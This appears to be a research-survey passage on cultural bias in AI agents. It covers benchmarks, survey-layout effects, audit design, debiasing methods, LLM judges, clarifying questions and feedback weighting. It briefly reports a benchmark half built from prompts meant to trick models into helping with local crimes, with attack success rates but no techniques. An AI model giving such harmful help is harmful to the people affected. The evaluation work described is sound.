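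XL-SafetyBench, published in May 2026, tests whether local models know local customs better than global models do. It covers ten countries, with 100 requests for each in the main local language. Each request has a cultural problem hidden inside a larger task. For example, a user in Türkiye might mention throwing away bread, which people there consider disrespectful. Two native speakers per country helped select the cases. The score is the share of on-topic answers that point out the problem. The table shows four of the ten global models.

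| Country | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 87% | 85% | 32% |
| Indonesia | 82% | 76% | 64% | 11% |
| France | 67% | 72% | 58% | 11% |
| India | 63% | 58% | 63% | 6% |
| Türkiye | 64% | 54% | 52% | 3% |

Mistral is a French company, but its model detected far fewer French problems than the American models did. The 27 models built for particular countries mostly did no better. Most scored below 15%, and several, including the French Lucie-7B and the Turkish WiroAI-9B, scored zero.

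Many of the local models are far smaller than the global ones, so the comparison partly reflects differences in size and budget. Size doesn't explain everything, because Choi and colleagues found large gaps for several big local models too. A cleaner test would compare one model before and after local training. Lack of knowledge also explains only some of the failures. The global models recognised 83.2% of the problems in short requests that contained little else, but 49.9% when the problem was a detail in a longer task, which is how an agent would usually encounter it.

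The benchmark's other half used prompts designed to trick models into helping with locally relevant crimes and other harms. Some local models rarely gave harmful help, apparently because they hadn't understood the request, a weakness that an ordinary safety score would hide. Of seven local models that the attacks fooled less than 35% of the time, four gave irrelevant or incoherent replies more often than proper refusals. The attacks succeeded only 8% of the time against CroissantLLM, a French model that scored near chance on a general knowledge test. Failure to understand requests is a poor safeguard for an agent, which may act on its misreading. However, the benchmark tested single replies, not agents.

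Some evidence favours local models. *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*, a 2026 article by Герцен in the Russian magazine Profile, reports a study in which GigaChat and YandexGPT, whose developers do the later training in Russia, reproduced Russian context more accurately than other models. However, the language of the question mattered more than the choice of model.

A model that fits a country's majority may still misrepresent its minorities, and very few studies have checked. The closest evidence comes from *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), which asked models about peoples who live on both sides of a national border, such as the Lahu, the De'ang and the Jingpo (known in Myanmar as Kachin). A failure the paper calls "political substitution" appeared only in models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek V3.2 in the main test and Qwen3.6 Max in a follow-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet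 4.6 had no cases, though Qwen had only nine. In all three follow-up models, asking in Chinese, the national language, made the answers worse by producing more "ossified" portrayals, which treat an identity as fixed, than asking in English.

The study also helps separate missing data from other causes. Every model failed one question about the Lahu in both languages, which suggests a gap in the training text. Both models in the main test failed questions about the Jingpo and the De'ang, but the other models failed them only occasionally, so the information was probably available. Collecting more text might help with the Lahu question, but for the other two, developers would need to change how their models use what they have already learned.

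## Detecting bias and learning from users' feedback

Better training data is worth paying for only if the agent's defaults suit its users better afterwards. Developers can check this by comparing the agent's choices with those people make for themselves, or by listening to users, who are the first to see when the agent has chosen the wrong gift or worded a message badly. But in a test, the effect of a layout change can be mistaken for a cultural difference, and users often approve what the agent does without checking it.

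### What a survey test measures

Much of the evidence that models lean Western comes from comparing their survey answers with people's. The human answers come from large samples, but the models' answers are less reliable.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered in surveys. They changed only the layout, reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, or about a third of a step on a question with four options. Changing the layout often moved a model's answers by more than that. The country a model seemed closest to could therefore depend on the layout.

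Telling the models which country to represent didn't bring their answers close to people's. On average, the gap between the models' answers and people's was 6.1 times the gap between two countries' answers. With a prompt that software had optimised, it was 1.9 times. Part of the gap probably arises because a model picks one option, while a country's average usually falls between two.

Khan and colleagues also repeated part of a study in which GPT-4o had appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. Without that option, the ranking returned. They caution against inferring stable values from forced answers. For an agent, though, the forced version may be more informative. An agent that has to send one gift can't answer "no preference", so a model that is neutral in a survey may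 still show a preference when it acts.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale. A country with middling views can therefore match a model well by coincidence, much as Mongolia did with DeepSeek-R1.

A sensible precaution is to test each question in several layouts and trust only the biases that persist across them. Khan and colleagues also want researchers to register their experiments in advance, so that nobody can try ten layouts and publish only the most striking result.

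### Names that pass for knowledge

Tests of free text have their own weakness. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audited 89,253 outputs from 12 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. In English, French and Chinese, the models completed sentences and wrote stories and news reports about 18 occupations. Another model picked out cultural markers, such as dishes, festivals and place names, and scored how relevant each was to the culture associated with each language. In all three languages, the markers were on average most relevant to that language's own culture, which looks like a good result.

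The researchers then trained a classifier to guess the source language from a single marker. It was right 99% of the time with the marker as written, 72% after they translated it into English, and 56% after they also masked the names, compared with 33% for random guessing. So the French markers were recognisable mostly by their French wording and names. Masking is a strict test because it also removes festivals and places that a writer might have chosen knowingly, and the classifier still kept about a third of its advantage over guessing. Still, an agent that writes "Bapak" and mentions a gamelan orchestra may not know the local customs, such as how much money to put in the envelope.

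This analysis covers only the 6.6% of the models' stories and news reports that contained a qualifying marker. People who rated the same markers agreed only moderately with one another, and they agreed less with the scoring model.

The audit found that gender stereotyping depended heavily on the task. The stereotype score is the share of characters whose gender fits the stereotype of their job minus the share whose gender contradicts it. With 40 women and 10 men in a job that people associate with women, it would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In English, sentence completions scored between 0.5 and 0.8, stories between 0.1 and 0.4, and news reports about zero. A developer who tested only news reports would have missed the heavy stereotyping in the same models' sentence completions. Similarly, testing an agent's opinions may reveal little about bias in the tasks it carries out for people.

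### What an audit of an agent has to record

An agent audit should therefore use errands and examine the steps an agent takes as well as the outcome. Suppose three agents each send the colleague in Yogyakarta a rice cooker. A test that recorded only the purchase would give all three the same score, but each went wrong for a different reason. The first searched only in English and never found the money envelope, so it needs better searches. The second found an Indonesian page about envelopes but left cash off its shortlist, so it needs to rank options better. The third chose cash, then found that its payment tool works only with shops, which cultural training would not fix.

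The record should include the searches and their language, the options found, the options dropped, any assumption or question the agent put to the user, and the final action. Comparing the options at each step with what people in the reference population would choose shows at which step bias enters. Repeating the errand with only the user's name or language changed shows whether that detail triggers the bias.

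An audit also needs enough test errands to distinguish bias from chance. If 70% of users would choose cash and the agent sends cash on 80 of 100 test errands, the difference is only about twice the standard error of 4.6 points. A community that makes up 2% of users would contribute about two of those errands, which is far too few to detect bias, so the audit has to include extra errands from small groups.

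Detecting bias also requires judges who know the place. For WorldBench, Ranaldi and colleagues assigned each of the eight settings 40 annotators who were born and lived in that country. The annotators checked whether each task was realistic for the person described, suited the local context and could be solved from the files supplied. Reviewers like these could also say which of the dropped options they would have wanted.

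### Correcting an answer before it goes out

A developer who finds a bias can try to remove it while the model runs, without retraining. Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, had five older models write interviews between a reporter and a local person, using 4,000 prompts covering ten cultures. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. The reporter sounded like an insider in an average of over 88% of the scripts set in the United States, but like an outsider in about 83% of those set in Papua New Guinea. Reporters asked Americans about their own choices but asked people in China or Pakistan to describe traditions.

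Giving GPT-4o relevant pages from Wikipedia or Reddit didn't help. Wan and colleagues then put fairness guidelines in the prompt and tried three kinds of review: a model that checked and revised its own draft, a critic with a separate reviser, and up to three rounds of critique, planning and rewriting. Across the five models, self-review cut the gap between the United States and the other nine cultures by 61% on average, and the critic and reviser cut it by 63%. For a smaller test with 500 prompts, the table gives the share of GPT-4o's scripts in which the reporter sounded like an outsider.

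| Method | United States | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 61% |
| Guidelines in the prompt | 49% | 86% |
| Model reviews its own draft | 72% | 84% |
| Separate critic and reviser | 66% | 87% |
| Up to three planned rewrites | 80% | 93% |

The gap closed because the reporter began to sound like an outsider to American culture too. In the other nine cultures, the reporter sounded more like an outsider after every correction. That may be acceptable in journalism, where a reporter shouldn't presume to share the interviewee's views. But an agent equally distant from every culture would be a poor result for the guest in Jakarta, who wants one that is at home with her customs.

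**A debate between cultures.** In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model different personas, including an urban planner in Amsterdam, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each persona answered a question about food, festivals, etiquette, daily habits or customs, then saw the other answers and revised its own to find common ground. A final model combined the five revised answers.

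They also tested whether asking in Chinese removes the Western lean, and found that it mostly shifted the lean towards East Asia. Without the cultural debate, between 38% and 48% of answers to the Chinese questions favoured East Asia, while 8% to 14% still favoured the West. The debate reduced the East Asian share to about 20%. The benchmark counts any lean as bias because its questions name no culture, though a user in Guangzhou might prefer an answer about their own city.

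How much the debate helped depends on who is judging. The table shows what share of GPT-4o's answers to the English questions each judge called unbiased.

| Judge | Ordinary answers | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4 | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 94% |
| Qwen 32B | 51% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 21% |
| Mistral | 17% | 17% |
| Llama 70B | 10% | 11% |
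| Average of the eight | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Panel of cultural personas | 69.0% | 86.0% |

The average rose by ten points, but only four of the eight judges rated the answers clearly better, and one rated them worse. GPT-4o, which was judging its own work, recorded the largest gain. Because of these disagreements, Tan and colleagues prefer the panel, in which several personas vote and the most common verdict wins. But votes for bias can split between cultures. If two of five judges label an answer unbiased and the other three label it Western, East Asian and African, the verdict is "unbiased" although most of the panel found a bias. Ties involving "unbiased" also count as "unbiased". These rules may partly explain the panel's higher figures.

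A claim that 86% of an agent's answers are unbiased means little unless it names the judge, and even a claim that this share rose or fell should be checked with more than one judge. Both kinds of judge here were language models. Ratings by people from the cultures concerned would show which to trust. Developers can also check a judge for simple faults. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) describes a test in which a judge compares the same two answers in English, in Chinese and with the languages mixed. The answers appear in both orders. If the verdict changes with the language, the judge is not measuring quality alone.

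### When agents ask, and what users do next

Users can correct errors that tests have missed. An agent can ask the guest in Jakarta before it acts, show her its assumptions, let her edit what it remembers about her, or accept corrections after the task is done. Asking matters most when only she has the information and a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with the sum in her mother's notebook.

A test of ten models cited in *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that agents' tendency to ask questions too rarely gets worse in longer conversations. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the tendency to developers training models mainly to answer questions, not to judge when to ask one. Instructions alone don't solve this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to ask either asked on every query or asked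 questions too vague to recover the missing information.

Their remedy trains the two skills separately. One reward depends on whether the model was right to ask at all. The other scores the question itself by how much the user's reply helps a fixed reference model predict the correct answer:

gain = ln P(correct answer, given the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the reply raises the correct answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The gain is zero if the probability doesn't change. This measure works for questions with a known answer. To use it for a task like choosing a wedding gift, a developer would first need a record of what each user wanted.

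An agent can also ask often without asking well. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and clear. An agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure but would annoy users whose requests were already clear. More questions don't always improve results, either. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask only relevant, answerable questions matched GPT-5's success on underspecified programming tasks with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. The users in that experiment were simulated, so it didn't test whether real users would lose patience with the questions.

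*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how real users work with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. Users most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Experienced users approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they also interrupted more, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. They had moved from checking each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. Programmers can do that because broken code usually fails visibly, but no error message warns a user that a letter to a colleague is over-familiar.

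**People check plans less after being asked about their preferences.** The best evidence on how people respond to such questions comes from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received a plan for each decision, and two of each person's three plans broke a stated requirement. For example, one plan had a lock arriving in two weeks when the user needed it within one.

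| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct plans unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty plans unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions about their preferences felt better understood and more satisfied than people whose preferences were filled in at random. They also accepted more plans, and had some reason to, because their plans followed the preferences they had just given. But acceptance rose about as much for faulty plans as for correct ones, so the questions made people more willing to accept plans without making them better at telling good plans from bad.

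Participants missed errors more often in parts of the plan that the agent had asked about. They accepted 60% of plans with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. If an agent asks the guest which class of train she prefers, then books that class on a train that arrives after the reception, she may well see that it remembered her answer and stop reading. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout the experiment, so a reminder alone isn't enough. Showing each requirement beside the detail meant to meet it might work better, but that needs testing. The participants were all native English speakers, and none of the errors was cultural.

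Stating an assumption interrupts the user less than asking a question, because she has to reply only if the assumption is wrong. She can read "One seat, on the assumption that you're going alone" in a second. Stating assumptions suits choices she can easily reverse, but it depends on careful reading, which Zheng and colleagues found people did less.

Users can correct an agent's mistake afterwards if the action can be undone, as with a draft or a refundable ticket. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. The share may be higher for personal agents, because nearly half of all the actions were software engineering, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action, sending an email to a customer, is close to what personal agents do routinely. Correction also depends on users checking what their agents have done, and on the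 deliberation site Habermolt, few users had ever revised an opinion their agent wrote for them.

### Trusting an agent because you helped to make it

Letting people edit the information an agent has about them seems to solve several problems, since they can remove stereotypes and add anything missing. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this for home energy decisions with 12 people in the UK. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, each person corrected their description, compared the agent's answers with their own on three scenarios, and refined the description where the answers differed.

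Participants mostly toned the descriptions down or added details, such as a health condition that made it dangerous to lower the heating. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell then gave the people and their agents new scenarios separately, and the match between their answers ranged from nearly complete to almost none. The agents never chose "neither", though some of the people did, and the agents expressed strong opinions more often. The agents matched their users best on questions where most of the people agreed with each other, and an agent needs to know least about its user to answer those.

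Some of the agents' errors were all in the same direction. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the user was against. These users often objected because they might need the car in a hurry. The interviews hadn't covered cars, so the agents relied on general values. Specific corrections could also have too strong an effect. One participant had opposed cheaper energy tariffs for poorer households, and the interview added this to the agent's description. The agent then opposed a later proposal that involved such a tariff, while its user was neutral.

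Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". People saw few tests, and most of those ended well because they kept refining the agent until it agreed with them. They may also have valued the agent because they helped to make it, or recognised themselves in statements that would fit almost anyone. Agreement grew partly because some people preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds.

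With 12 participants and no comparison group, the study can't show that taking part caused the overtrust. People might have trusted an agent built from the survey alone just as much. Opinions on unfamiliar subjects also shift from one week to the next, so some mismatches are weak evidence about the agent. The gap between users' confidence and the agents' performance on new questions is still a good reason to test an agent on cases that nobody used to adjust it, and to show the user the result. Fell also suggests limiting the agent to actions on which it has matched its user, or presenting it as a well-informed adviser rather than a copy of the person. But no individual user could have noticed that the agents all leaned the same way on car charging, because that requires comparing many agents.

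### Whose feedback counts

Developers can also use ratings and corrections to train the next version of an agent. If each one counts equally, the users who send the most will have the most influence on that version. Participation can be uneven, as it is in Community Notes, the system in which users of X rate notes that add context to posts. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that the most active 1% of raters supplied 23.1% of the ratings, and the most active 10% supplied 61.5%. Feedback on agents may follow a different pattern.

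Suppose 70% of users prefer A and 30% prefer B, and those who prefer A send twice as much feedback per person, so that A receives 82% of the feedback. If the model already chose A 70% of the time, preference training with β = 1 would raise that to 92%, compared with 84% if everyone had sent the same amount of feedback. But active users don't always side with the majority. The most active tenth of users on Community Notes submit 61.5% of the ratings, so if they all preferred B and everyone else preferred A, B would win even though only 10% of users preferred it.

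Giving each person the same total weight, however many ratings they send, corrects for heavy users but not for people who send none, some of whom will have left because the agent served them badly. If 70% of users prefer A and 30% prefer B, and half of those who prefer B leave, 82% of the remaining users will prefer A. Their feedback will then exaggerate the original majority, even if each person's counts equally.

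Treating silence as approval can mislead developers in the same direction. Suppose an agent sends cash on behalf of 100 guests. Sixty wanted cash, and half of the other 40 don't correct the agent because doing so takes effort. A developer who counts every uncorrected errand as a success will record 80% approval. Having the agent ask a couple of friendly questions first could raise that figure further, since people are more likely to accept a result after answering them, whether or not it is right.

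The form of feedback also affects what an agent can learn from it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) cites an analysis that found ChatGPT's feedback interface encouraged simple, frequent ratings and discouraged collective input. It also cites evidence that average scores hid the preferences of minority groups. A thumbs-down on a rice cooker could mean that the guest wanted to give cash, that the cooker cost too much or that it arrived late. The paper also describes an experiment in which a model learned more from feedback on particular parts of a system than from feedback on the whole output. An agent that showed its searches and shortlist would let the guest point to the step that went wrong.

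Developers can also seek feedback that the usual sources miss. The French government runs a site, described in *compar:IA* (2026), where people type requests, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Fewer than 6% of the requests use the site's suggestions, so the data reflect what visitors want to ask. The site gives French speakers more say in a field where English dominates, although the people who choose to visit it aren't a cross-section of France.

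A developer can keep a correction in the guest's own memory file instead of pooling it with other users' corrections. It then works for her however unusual her preference is, because the majority's corrections can't override it. The drawback is that the next guest with the same custom will have to explain it again.
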